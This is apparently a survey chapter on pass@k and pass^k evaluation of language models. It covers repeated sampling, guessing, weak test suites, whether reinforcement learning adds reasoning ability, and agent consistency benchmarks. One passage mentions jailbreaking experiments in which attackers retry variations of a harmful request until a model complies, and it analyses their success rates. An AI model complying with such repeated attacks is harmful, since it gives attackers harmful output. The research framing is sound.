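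Lean and unit tests can check proofs and programs automatically, so a user can find the successful attempt, but the word problems had no such checker. Brown and colleagues tried three ways of choosing one answer per problem: taking the most common answer, taking the one a separate scoring model rated highest, and combining the two. On MATH, the share of problems for which Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.44% with 10,000. The share for which the best method chose a correct answer rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%. Majority voting fails when a correct answer appears ten times in 10,000 samples and a wrong one appears more often.

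### Why the average follows a power law

Brown and colleagues noticed that the success rate often followed a simple curve as the number of attempts grew. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, wrote it as

−log(pass@k) ≈ a·k^(−b),

where pass@k is the average over the benchmark, and a and b are positive constants. When pass@k is high, the left-hand side is roughly the share of problems still unsolved. The formula therefore implies that every tenfold increase in attempts divides the unsolved share by the same factor.

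This power law is puzzling because the chance that a single problem remains unsolved falls exponentially with more attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, that chance is (1 − p)^k after k attempts. With p = 0.1, it is 35% after 10 attempts and less than 0.003% after 100. Schaeffer and colleagues confirmed that each problem in the data followed the exponential curve, even where the average followed a power law.

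The power law comes from how p varies between problems. Suppose a benchmark has problems with every value of p from 0 to 1 in equal proportion. The average unsolved share after k attempts is the integral of (1 − p)^k from 0 to 1, which equals 1/(k + 1). That is about 9% after 10 attempts and 1% after 100, a power law with b = 1. The first few attempts solve the easy problems, and most of those left have a very small p. Each problem's chance of remaining unsolved falls exponentially with k, but when p is very small it falls so slowly that these problems come to dominate the average.

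Schaeffer and colleagues proved more generally that if the density of very hard problems, those with p near 0, is proportional to p^(b − 1), then the unsolved share falls as k^(−b) when k is large. Under mild conditions, they also proved the converse, that if the unsolved share follows this power law, the density has this form near p = 0.

The theory also explains an exception in experiments on jailbreaking, where an attacker tries many variations of a harmful request until a model complies. Most models followed a power law, but attacks on Llama 3 8B Instruct succeeded faster than any power law would predict. They succeeded on every prompt within the permitted number of attempts, so the model had no concentration of prompts with a tiny p.

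Since p stays the same throughout, a power law in k doesn't mean that the model improves with practice. The curve depends on the benchmark's mix of problems as well as on the model, and it flattens below 100% if the model can never solve some of them. The average pass@1 is also a poor guide to pass@k. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, reanalysed the Llama-3-8B-Instruct samples from MATH, on which the model averaged 27% per attempt. If all the problems had been equally hard, ten attempts would have solved 96% of them. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

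### Guessing

A high pass@k shows that the model produced accepted answers to many problems within k attempts. It is weak evidence of ability on multiple-choice questions and on numerical questions with few plausible answers, because random guessing soon succeeds. In *Beyond Pass@k*, Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on probability problems whose answers took only 30 different values. Its pass@k reached 100% with 8,192 attempts per problem, but guessing among the 30 values at random would reach 97% in 100 attempts.

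Guessing may also account for some of Pythia-160M's 57% on MATH, where many answers are short numbers. On CodeContests, where a guess can't produce a working program, every Pythia model scored zero even with 10,000 attempts. Brown and colleagues suspected a lack of code in Pythia's training, which would also explain the zero. They checked for guessing in Llama-3-8B-Instruct by reading 105 of its GSM8K solutions that reached the right answer. The reasoning was correct in more than 90% of them, including most of those for problems the model rarely solved.

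For programs and formal proofs, even a very low p can be good evidence of ability. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, Harding and Sharadin's random model UNIFORM would write any particular 50-token function with a probability of about 1 in 10^235. If a model writes a working one once in 1,000 attempts, that success is due almost entirely to the model, because the checker only discards the 999 failures. On a four-option question, by contrast, random guessing can get a near-perfect score if the model has many tries and a checker that knows the answer picks out the correct guess.

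Dragoi and colleagues propose a measure called Cover@τ, the share of problems that a model solves with probability at least τ. They prove that pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all values of τ, with weights k(1 − τ)^(k − 1). At k = 100, more than 99% of the weight falls on values of τ below 0.05, so pass@100 mostly measures whether the model ever succeeds. Across five sets of maths problems that differed from its training examples, the Qwen model solved 14.9% of the problems at least a fifth of the time, but only 1.1% at least four fifths of the time. A threshold excludes guessing only if it is higher than the success rate of guessing, so a τ of 0.2 would be too low for four-option questions.

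### Wrong programs that pass the tests

A correct program is hard to guess, but a wrong one can pass if the tests are weak. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) introduced HumanEval+, which increased HumanEval's average number of tests per problem from 7.7 to 764. The new tests caught wrong programs that the original ones had accepted, on problems of every difficulty. The paper also reported defects in 18 of HumanEval's 164 reference solutions, ten of which did the wrong thing.

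In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) used the two sets of tests to study what happens when someone keeps sampling until a program passes. They accepted programs that passed the original tests, then checked them with the larger set. One problem was to write a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. An accepted program wrongly rounded decimals to whole numbers, but it passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

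More attempts don't solve this problem. Suppose correct programs always pass, and the tests also accept a share f of wrong ones. The chance that an accepted program is correct is then

p/(p + f(1 − p)).

If f is 2% and the model solves a problem half the time (p = 50%), 98% of the accepted programs are correct. If p is 1%, only 34% are. More sampling makes it more likely that some program passes, but an accepted program still has a 34% chance of being correct. Hard problems need more attempts, so programs that pass only after many attempts are more likely to be wrong, as Stroebl and colleagues observed.

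They then gave each correct program a value of 1 and each wrong one a penalty. When the penalty was four times the value of a correct program, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models shown, even with free computing. Weaker models also wrote a larger share of false solutions, and some of them could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o with any number of samples.

This seems to contradict Brown and colleagues' finding that weak models with many attempts beat GPT-4o's single attempt, but the studies graded programs differently. Brown and colleagues used the same tests to accept a program and to score it, so a wrong program that passed would have counted as a success. CodeContests has more thorough tests than HumanEval, which reduces the problem, and Lean proofs don't have it at all. The tests can also reject correct programs, as they did on 35 of the 122 CodeContests problems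 that Brown and colleagues checked, where they rejected solutions that the dataset itself lists as correct. On SWE-bench Lite, 11.3% of the problems had tests that could pass a program on one run and fail it on another, although removing those problems made little difference to the results.

### Finding the one good answer

Repeated sampling helps less when the user has no tests for picking out a correct program. Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the score of the best of k samples, chosen by an oracle that already knows the tests. With 100 samples and such an oracle, a version of Codex with extra training on standalone functions solved 77.5% of HumanEval. It solved 44.5% when they instead chose the program to which the model gave the highest average probability per token. That was better than the 37.7% it solved with a single sample, but more than half of the benefit of repeated sampling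 was lost.

Newer work shows the same gap. When *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) raised the number of samples from 8 to 16 on a set of hard geometry problems, pass@k rose from 60.3% to 68.9%, but the accuracy of the selected answers rose only from 37.9% to 38.0%. Asking other language models to judge the answers is of limited help, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers on a set of maths problems fooled at least six of eight model judges.

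Iyengar also built a planner that uses a small set of tasks with known answers to decide how to split a budget between attempts and checking. Across seven benchmarks, it came within 0.8 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight. Every fixed rule, such as always using the strongest model, lost at least 2.5 points in at least one setting. Repeated sampling still works in 2026, but its effectiveness depends on the checker and the mix of problems, so an evaluator has to measure both.

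### When one success is enough

Defenders of pass@k can reply that one success in thousands of attempts is enough for some purposes, such as proving a theorem or breaking into a system. If a program can recognise success, nobody has to read the failed attempts, which use only computing time.

Proof search fits this description best. Adamczewski and Bloom report that researchers ran a proof-search agent on all 353 Erdős problems that then had formal statements in a public collection, and that it resolved nine. A success rate below 3% would be useless in most software, but here each success was a new mathematical result. According to *Eureka* (2026), a basic loop that alternated between writing a proof and checking it in Lean solved the same nine, but cost more on the hardest ones. The loop could use Lean's feedback, so its attempts were not independent, unlike those in *Large Language Monkeys*.

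Without a formal checker, people have to read the many candidate solutions that the same kind of search produces. *LeanMarathon* (2026) cites a Google DeepMind project in which only 6.5% of 200 graded candidate solutions to Erdős problems were "meaningfully correct". Lean would have rejected the invalid proofs, but people would still have had to confirm that each formal statement matched Erdős's question.

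The reply also depends on attempts being cheap. A success takes 1/p attempts on average, so a task with p = 0.001 takes 1,000. Those attempts would cost $7.20 at the $0.0072 per attempt that DeepSeek's model cost on SWE-bench Lite, but about $550,000 at the roughly $550 that each of GPT-6 Astra's unsuccessful attempts cost in the official Erdős run. The price of a success should therefore include the failed attempts. *Eureka* counts every failed attempt in the price of its own proof service, which was $0.17 per problem on PutnamBench, a set of university competition problems.

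Some security work also has a simple automatic signal. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026), models looked for flaws in the core of Windows by running test programs in virtual machines, where a crash shows that something has gone wrong. Grok had the highest hit rate, with four crashes per 100 runs, and DeepSeek had the lowest cost, at $11 per distinct bug. Without such a signal, repetition mostly gives people more to check. The security company Snyk ran models five times on identical code for *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026). About half of the reported flaws that did not match any found by Snyk's own scanner appeared in only one of the five runs, and a developer would have to investigate each one to learn whether it was real.

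Even with a good checker, repetition can stop helping early. *Patch-to-PoC* (2026) gave an agent 100 known flaws in the Linux kernel and asked it to write a program that triggered each one. The agent triggered 56 in the first run and 52 in the second. If every flaw had been equally hard, two runs would have triggered about 79 at least once, but the actual total was 63. A third attempt at the remaining flaws added one more, and further attempts added none. For the last 36, the chance of success per attempt may be zero or just small, but a user who wanted them solved would probably do better to change the setup than to make a few more identical attempts.

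## Whether reinforcement learning adds ability or consistency

Repeated sampling finds a model's rare successes but leaves the model unchanged. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains the model on those successes so that it produces them more often. This method is behind much of the recent progress in mathematics and programming. Researchers disagree about whether RLVR lets a model solve problems it could not solve before or only makes it solve the same problems more reliably.

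A common version of the method, called GRPO, repeats four steps:

1. The model writes a group of answers to one problem, often eight.
2. A checker gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. In mathematics it compares the final answer with a known one, and in programming it runs tests.
3. The software computes each answer's *advantage*, which is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation.
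4. Training adjusts the model so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and answers with a negative advantage become less likely.

If two of eight answers are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer then has an advantage of about +1.73, and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem in that round. For a problem the model solves once in a thousand attempts, more than 99% of groups of eight contain no correct answer.

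### The base model catches up

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before reinforcement learning, which they call base models, with the same models after it. For mathematics they used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, and a Qwen model specialised in mathematics, and trained versions that other groups had released. The six sets of mathematics problems ranged from grade-school arithmetic to AIME 2024, a competition for strong American school students. They also tested two pairs of models on programming and one pair on mathematics problems with images. They typically drew 128, 256 or 1,024 answers per problem and estimated pass@k for every k up to that number.

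The trained models scored higher at k = 1, but the base models overtook them as k rose into the tens or hundreds. This happened on mathematics, programming and image problems. On the Minerva set, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine percentage points ahead at k = 128.

In a separate experiment, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves and tested it at intervals on 821 competition problems that were not in its training set:

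| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On AIME 2024, which has 30 problems, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once. The trained version solved 19 of those 23. In one stretch of about 50 programming problems, the trained model solved 20, including one that its base model had not.

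Yue and colleagues concluded that current RLVR makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already reach, while putting some others out of reach, and that the base model's abilities limit what the trained model can solve. Their own results suggest that this loss is less universal than their conclusion implies. They tried six training algorithms on Qwen2.5-7B, and one of them, Reinforce++, raised pass@1 on the 821 problems to 28.0% and pass@256 slightly, to 69.7%.

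### How one score can rise while the other falls

Suppose a benchmark has three problems, and training changes the model's success probability on each:

| | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Problem A | 0.40 | 0.95 |
| Problem B | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| Problem C | 0.03 | 0 |
| pass@1 | 21% | 60% |
| pass@10 | 72% | 67% |
| pass@100 | 98% | 67% |

The trained model is much better on a single attempt. But it never solves C, so its pass@k can't rise above two thirds, and the base model overtakes it at k = 8. GRPO can produce this pattern because only 22% of groups of eight contain a correct answer to C, which gives the model little to learn from on that problem. Meanwhile, the model keeps learning from A and B, and what it learns may favour an approach that fails on C.

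Cover@τ, a measure from Dragoi and colleagues, counts a problem as solved only if the success probability is at least τ. It describes the same change but doesn't require a choice of k. With τ = 0.8, the base model solves none of the three problems and the trained model solves two. With τ = 0.01, the base model solves all three and the trained model still solves two.

Dragoi and colleagues used the measure to compare their Qwen model with five trained versions of it. On maths problems that differed from the training examples, GRPO raised the share solved at least 80% of the time from 1.1% to 12.0%. KL-Cov, a training method designed to keep the model's answers varied, raised it to 23.3%. On the probability problems among these, the base model led when τ was below 0.01, but its score fell sharply when they raised τ to 0.025. Much of its lead at large k therefore came from problems it solved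 less than once in 40 attempts, some perhaps by guessing.

They also proved that if one model's Cover@τ is at least as high as another's at every threshold, its pass@k is at least as high at every k. So if two pass@k curves really cross, each model must have the higher Cover@τ at some threshold. Cover@τ shows this trade-off, but it can't settle the dispute, because whether training "added" a problem depends on the threshold. If training raises the success rate on a problem from 0.01 to 0.9, the problem counts as added at τ = 0.2 but not at τ = 0.005, because the model was already above that threshold before training.

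### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, replied that many of the base models' successes at large k are right answers with faulty reasoning. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses at a problem would include the right answer 64% of the time.

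CoT-Pass@K counts an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the chain of thought, the model's written reasoning, are correct. The study that proposed it compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained with RLVR, and used a smaller language model to check each chain of thought several times. On ordinary pass@K, the base model caught up with the trained model, as in earlier results. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 for every K up to 1,024. The AIME 2025 result is better evidence because the competition took place after the base model's training data ended. The advantage was less clear on two easier sets, where the base model solved most problems with correct reasoning within a few attempts, and there was no improvement on Minerva.

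Wen and colleagues also offered a proof that RLVR favours correct reasoning even though the checker sees only the answer. Let α be the chance that correct reasoning leads to a right answer, β the chance that incorrect reasoning does, and c the share of attempts with correct reasoning. In a large group, the average advantage of an attempt with correct reasoning is

(1 − c)(α − β)/σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. This is positive whenever α is greater than β, so training makes correct reasoning more common. With α = 0.9, β = 0.1 and c = 0.2, it is about +1.46, against −0.36 for incorrect reasoning. However, the proof needs some attempts with correct reasoning to reinforce. It explains how training makes sound reasoning more frequent, which Yue and colleagues would accept, and doesn't show that training creates reasoning the base model never produced.

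Yue and colleagues had already checked whether the base model was guessing. They read its reasoning on the 25 grade-school problems it solved in fewer than 5% of attempts, and found at least one valid solution to 24 of them. On AIME 2024, they first removed 12 problems that the model seemed able to guess without reasoning, and the curves followed a similar pattern on the other 18. Among the hardest problems the base model still solved, five of the six clear cases had a valid solution. These checks were careful but small. Wen and colleagues checked far more answers but used a fallible model to judge them, and a judge that requires complete reasoning may reject a sound solution that skips steps.

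Their reply makes the AIME crossing weak evidence that the base model reasons its way to more solutions than the trained one. It weakens the programming results much less, because working programs are very hard to guess.

### Longer training and a stricter test of the crossing

According to Wen and colleagues, the ProRL paper suggested that other groups may have trained on a single subject and stopped before their models could explore. The paper reported that its 1.5-billion-parameter model developed new patterns of reasoning after longer training on a wider range of subjects, though it also acknowledged some losses in pass@k.

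Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, tested ProRL and other public models with stricter statistics. The pass@k curves of a trained model and its base model can cross by chance, and separate error bars at each k don't solve this because the estimates at different k reuse the same answers. Yang subtracted the base model's pass@k from the trained model's on the same problems and drew a 95% confidence band around the whole difference curve. A crossing counted only if the band was entirely above zero at some smaller k and entirely below zero at some larger k.

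Nine trained models were tested this way, with limits of between 3,000 and 16,000 tokens per answer. Only one passed, narrowly, and it no longer did so after a correction for the number of tests. The nine included four of the models that Yue and colleagues had used. The curves for these four crossed visibly at k between 25 and 74, but chance could explain three of the crossings. The test could also have missed real crossings. In simulations of one comparison, ProRL's at 16,000 tokens, it had only a 14% chance of confirming a crossing of the estimated size.

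The token limit also mattered, because a tight one hid the base model's advantage at large k. DeepScaleR writes shorter answers than its base model, so a limit of 8,000 tokens cut off 31% of the base model's answers but only 12% of DeepScaleR's. The curves didn't cross at that limit. They crossed visibly at 16,000 tokens, and at 32,000 the crossing passed the test.

Yang then used a limit of 32,000 tokens and 1,060 competition problems that were not in DeepScaleR's training data, with 128 answers per problem from each model:

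| Trained model | Change in pass@1 (points) | Change in pass@128 (points) | Confirmed crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | +7.6 | −2.0 | yes |
| ProRL-1.5B | +11.4 | −2.1 | yes |
| AceReason-7B | +5.3 | +0.8 | no |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | +3.7 | −0.1 | no |

ProRL solved 11 problems that its base model had failed in all 128 attempts, but it failed all 128 attempts on 33 problems that the base model had solved at least once. The 11 gains give some support to the ProRL developers' claim that reinforcement learning adds ability. They don't show that the base model was unable to solve those problems, because 128 failures are compatible with a success probability as high as 2.3%.

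The losses were also concentrated in a few problems. The base model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, ProRL solved one of them 105 times and never solved the other. On problems like the second, the trained models mostly finished their answers normally but kept reaching the same wrong answer. Yang gave ProRL the first 4,096 tokens of a correct solution to each of nine such problems, nearly the whole solution in most cases, but it reached the right answer only 17% of the time.

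Yue and colleagues were right that RLVR can make a model lose some solutions, but it doesn't cause a general decline on hard problems. Yang found that training improved average performance on hard problems but made the model converge on a wrong answer to 2% or 3% of the problems that its base model could solve.

### An answer that appears once in a thousand tries

The claim that training only brings out what was already there depends on the assumption that a rare correct answer counts as an ability. *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* (2026) makes the same assumption when it describes pass@k as a direct test of whether a correct reasoning path exists anywhere in a model's output distribution. But its test uses k = 8, which would miss a one-in-a-thousand answer more than 99% of the time. The existence of a correct path is also a very weak requirement, since even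 Harding and Sharadin's random model UNIFORM would meet it. Yue and colleagues recognise this, and base their argument on solutions that appear within about a thousand attempts.

They also measured the probability that the base model assigned to each token of the trained model's answers, and found that these answers were about as likely as the base model's own more typical ones. This is evidence that the trained model's writing resembles the base model's. But they used only two AIME problems, and the measurement is a poor guide to how often the base model would get the whole solution right.

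A success rate of about one in a thousand can have different causes. Suppose a problem takes ten steps. One model gets each step right half the time, so it completes all ten once in 1,024 attempts on average. Another always gets the first nine right but can't do the tenth, so it guesses at random from 1,024 possibilities. Both models have the same pass@k at every k. The first can do every step but lacks consistency, and if training raises its success on each step to 95%, it will solve the whole problem 60% of the time. The second lacks knowledge that the tenth step requires. Rewarding its lucky guess might teach it the answer to that problem, but wouldn't help it with the next one.

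An evaluator can tell these cases apart by reading the failures, testing the steps separately, and checking whether the improvement carries over to new problems, but not from pass@k alone.

Even when a model has every part of a skill before training, saying it "already had the ability" is true only of a particular setup. If it answers a problem correctly once in a thousand attempts, 5,000 attempts will include a correct answer about 99% of the time, and a reliable checker can identify it. The model can therefore solve the problem with the checker and that many attempts, but not on its own, at least by Harding and Sharadin's requirement that success be reliable. After training, it can solve the problem without that help. Calling this change mere consistency understates it, since many long tasks consist of steps that a model can already do separately.

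### Why pass@k does not forecast training

Pass@k describes how the current model performs when sampled with particular settings. Yue and colleagues went further by treating the base model's pass@256 as an upper bound and measuring how far each algorithm fell short of it. They found a gap of more than 40 points for all six algorithms and took this as a sign that better algorithms were possible. The base model's pass@256 is a reasonable target for training that only reweights existing answers, but further training can change the answers themselves.

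Yue and colleagues also tested distillation, in which a model learns from solutions written by a stronger one. A distilled 7-billion-parameter model stayed clearly above its base model across the whole pass@k curve. They applied the limit they found only to current RLVR, and left open whether much more RLVR training could take a model beyond its base model.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, combined the two methods. They sampled 256 answers per problem to find problems a model could barely solve or couldn't solve at all. They then trained the model on a teacher's solutions to ten problems of each kind, continued with ordinary GRPO, and ran this cycle three times. Across five models, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points over the base models, whereas RLVR alone lowered it by 0.5. The exact figure is uncertain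 because two of the three test sets have only 30 problems. The experiment shows that a few outside examples can make unsolved problems trainable, because the model then produces some correct answers for GRPO to reward. It doesn't show that reinforcement learning can find the new solutions by itself, since they came partly from the teacher.

Yang also trained five copies of one 1.5-billion-parameter model and tested them on 3,000 new problems, with up to 4,096 attempts on the hard ones. One version of GRPO raised pass@1 by 23 points, while supervised training on reference solutions raised it by 12. At k = 4,096, however, the supervised model solved 24 more problems than the base model, and the four GRPO versions solved 10 to 17 fewer than the base model, although only one of the four crossings passed Yang's test. All five copies started with the same pass@k curve, so no one could have used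 that curve to predict which would gain solutions and which would lose them.

A curve measured at one k doesn't reliably predict the same model's results at a much larger k. If a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of solving one problem per attempt and a 1 in 100,000 chance of solving another, 256 attempts will usually produce no successes on either. With 4,096 attempts, the model has a 98% chance of solving the first and a 4% chance of solving the second. When Yang used 256 answers per problem to predict the results at 4,096, the central estimates had the wrong sign for the supervised model and for one of the GRPO versions.

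### What an evaluator can use

Someone who gets one attempt per task should usually prefer the model trained with RLVR, since the gain in pass@1 is large and appears in nearly every comparison. Someone with a reliable checker and a budget for hundreds of attempts should test both versions, because the base model may solve a few problems that the trained one no longer can. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends reporting the change in pass@256 next to pass@1 for this reason. The report should also state the token limit and how many answers it cut off.

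An evaluator will learn more from extra problems than from extra attempts at the same ones. In Yang's simulations of the DeepScaleR comparison at 16,000 tokens, tests using about a million answers detected the trained model's losses 88% of the time with 4,000 problems and 49% of the time with 1,000.

In a risk assessment, the trained model's failures are poor evidence that its base model would fail too, because the base model may still solve some of the same tasks. Either model might also exceed its measured pass@k after further training, so evaluators sometimes fine-tune a model to reveal abilities that prompting misses.

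It is not yet known whether much longer training on much larger models would keep adding solutions. The largest model in these experiments had 32 billion parameters, most of the problems were mathematical, and the DeepScaleR and ProRL training runs were at least 17 times as long as Yang's controlled runs. The experiments also did not cover agents that use tools and respond to feedback over many steps. Yue and colleagues thought that kind of training might lead models to solutions they would not otherwise find.

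## Agents and chatbots that succeed once but not every time

An airline that lets a chatbot change bookings needs nearly every attempt to work, because each failure affects a customer. The airline can't keep the best of a hundred attempts, as someone searching for a proof can.

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, built a benchmark for this kind of work and introduced pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed, to score it. It has 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. Each attempt has three stages:

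1. A language model plays the customer. It follows an instruction that the agent can't see, such as to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions.
2. The agent talks to the customer, reads the company's policy, and uses software tools to look up and change records.
3. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the one correct final state. It also checks that the agent's messages contained any required information, such as the amount of a refund.

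In the water bottle task, the shop's policy doesn't allow both the return and the exchange. The customer is instructed to choose whichever saves more money, so the agent passes only if it returns the bottle, changes nothing else and states both possible savings. The conversation can go differently each time because software generates both sides of it by random sampling.

GPT-4o, one of the best models of the time, solved about 61% of the shop tasks on a single attempt, but its pass^8, the chance of solving a task in all eight attempts, was only about 25%. If its chance of success had been 61% on every task, pass^8 would have been about 2%. Most of the 25% must therefore have come from tasks that GPT-4o solved nearly every time. Much better models have since replaced GPT-4o, but evaluators still use pass^8.

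### Estimating the chance of an unbroken run

Suppose an agent makes n attempts at a task and c of them succeed. Yao and colleagues estimate pass^k as the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain only successes:

C(c, k)/C(n, k).

If 8 of 10 attempts succeed and k is 4, there are C(10, 4) = 210 groups of four, of which C(8, 4) = 70 contain only successes. The estimate is 70/210, or 33.3%. The benchmark score is again the average over tasks.

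Raising the observed success rate to the fourth power instead gives 0.8^4, or 41.0%. This shortcut is too high on average, whereas the one for pass@k is too low. Milletarì and Kundu explain that lucky batches raise the fourth power by more than unlucky ones lower it. If p really is 0.8, the shortcut averages 46.9% over many batches of ten, while the estimate from groups averages the correct 41.0%.

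The estimate from groups also has a drawback, because it is zero for any task with fewer than k successes. A task that an agent solves 19 times out of 20 therefore adds nothing to pass^20, while the shortcut gives it 0.95^20, or about 36%.

### How a less accurate model can be more consistent

Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, introduced Thinkingbox, a larger benchmark of this kind. Its 507 tasks are set in five fictional businesses: a shop, a hotel group, a car insurer, and the internal support desks of a bank and a consulting firm. They ran 18 models 20 times on each task, or 10,140 attempts per model. They reset the database before every attempt, and an attempt fails if the agent leaves out a required change, gets one wrong or makes an extra one.

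Five of the models show how much the pattern of successes can differ:

| Model | pass@1 | Tasks solved 20 times | Tasks solved 1 to 19 times | Tasks never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 408 | 31 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 38 | 415 | 54 |

Kimi-K3 solved 93.89% of the tasks at least once, the highest share of any model, but it solved only 68 of the 507 tasks, or 13.4%, on all 20 attempts. Li and colleagues report its pass^20 as 17.60% because they used the shortcut, since the estimate from groups makes weak models hard to tell apart. For Claude Opus 5, they report 47.53%, which is exactly the share of tasks it solved on all 20 attempts, so the published results seem to mix the two methods.

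GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on pass@1 and second on pass^20, regardless of the method used. Its average was almost the same as Kimi-K3's, but it either always solved or never solved three quarters of the tasks. Kimi-K3 had mixed results on four fifths of them, and solved those about 55% of the time on average. Requiring success on every attempt lowers the score only on tasks with mixed results, so Kimi-K3's score fell much further. For the same reason, GPT-6 Astra overtook GPT-5.4, which scored seven points higher on pass@1.

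A randomly chosen successful attempt by GPT-6 Astra has a 78% chance of coming from a task the model solved all 20 times. For Kimi-K3, the chance is 23%. An evaluator therefore needs to know how a model's successes are usually distributed across tasks before treating one success as a sign of reliability.

Li and colleagues don't explain why GPT-6 Astra is so consistent. Both models ran at the same temperature, so temperature isn't the reason. GPT-6 Astra may interpret each policy the same way every time, which would make it right on every attempt or wrong on every attempt.

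The simulated customer also adds some variation. Li and colleagues had two language models check 19,390 of its replies, and the models flagged 6.3% for unsupported or contradictory claims. Human reviewers agreed with only about half of the flags in a sample. However, the flag rate ranged from 0.4% in conversations with one agent to 24% with another, so some agents may have faced a less dependable customer. On 477 of the tasks, the scoring ignores what the agent tells the customer at the end, so an agent can make the right change, describe it wrongly and still pass.

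The same benchmark gives some evidence that reinforcement learning mostly makes tool-using agents more consistent on tasks they can already solve sometimes, as in much of the work on mathematics. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B on 187 other business tasks, which raised its pass@1 from 51.7% to 60.8%. When Milletarì and Kundu compared the two versions, the difference was no longer statistically significant at pass@5 and had almost disappeared at pass@20. The success rate rose on 291 tasks and fell on 126. These results come from one short training run on one model.

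Coding agents show a similar drop when they have to succeed repeatedly. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 284 tasks in answering questions about software, writing tests or reorganising code. GPT-5.4 averaged 43.5% per attempt but solved only 29.2% of the tasks on all three attempts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 31.6% to 14.4%. A language model graded part of the work, so inconsistent grading may account for some of the drop.

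### Easy questions in four versions

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) looked for inconsistency on questions that most people find easy, where failures would be more surprising than on long business tasks. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many at the front are not steaming. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

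The benchmark, from Google DeepMind and other Google teams, has 544 prompts in 136 families. Each family has an original prompt, called the seed, and three variants that change details such as names, layout or the order of clauses. The variants require the same skill as the seed but may have different answers. Kelly and colleagues ran 18 models six times on each prompt, without tools.

Their main measure is called family pass^4. If c₁, c₂, c₃ and c₄ are the numbers of correct answers to the four prompts, each out of six, a family's score is

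[C(c₁, 4)/15] × [C(c₂, 4)/15] × [C(c₃, 4)/15] × [C(c₄, 4)/15],

where 15 is C(6, 4), the number of ways to choose four attempts from six. The result estimates the chance that a model gets all 16 answers right when it answers each prompt four times. The benchmark score is the average over the 136 families.

The measure is very strict. Suppose a model answers three of the prompts correctly every time and the fourth five times out of six. It gets 23 of 24 answers right, or 96%, but the family scores 33% because C(5, 4)/15 is one third. One more mistake on the same prompt lowers the score to 7%.

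The top five models scored 96% to 98% on pass@1 but averaged 85.8% on family pass^4:

| Model | pass@1 | Prompt solved at least once in 4 | Prompt solved 4 times in 4 | Family pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 98.4% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.9% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 98.0% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
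| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |

If a model had a 97% chance of answering correctly on every prompt, it would get all 16 answers to a prompt right only 61% of the time. The top five models do much better than that because their mistakes are concentrated in a few prompts.

Kelly and colleagues describe the shortfall as a gap between what models can do and what they do reliably. That description is misleading for GPT-6.2 Astra, which gets about 2% of the prompts wrong nearly every time and the rest right nearly every time. The share of prompts it solves at least once in four attempts is only 0.4 percentage points higher than the share it solves on all four. The paper measures ability by whether a model gets at least one of 16 answers across four prompts right, and GPT-6.2 Astra scores 100% on that measure. But a correct answer to one prompt doesn't show that a model can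 answer the other three.

Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall comes from prompts that a model failed on all six attempts, and about half from prompts that it solved on some attempts but not others. Small models have many more of these inconsistently solved prompts. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite solved 83.6% of prompts at least once in four attempts but 52.6% on all four attempts.

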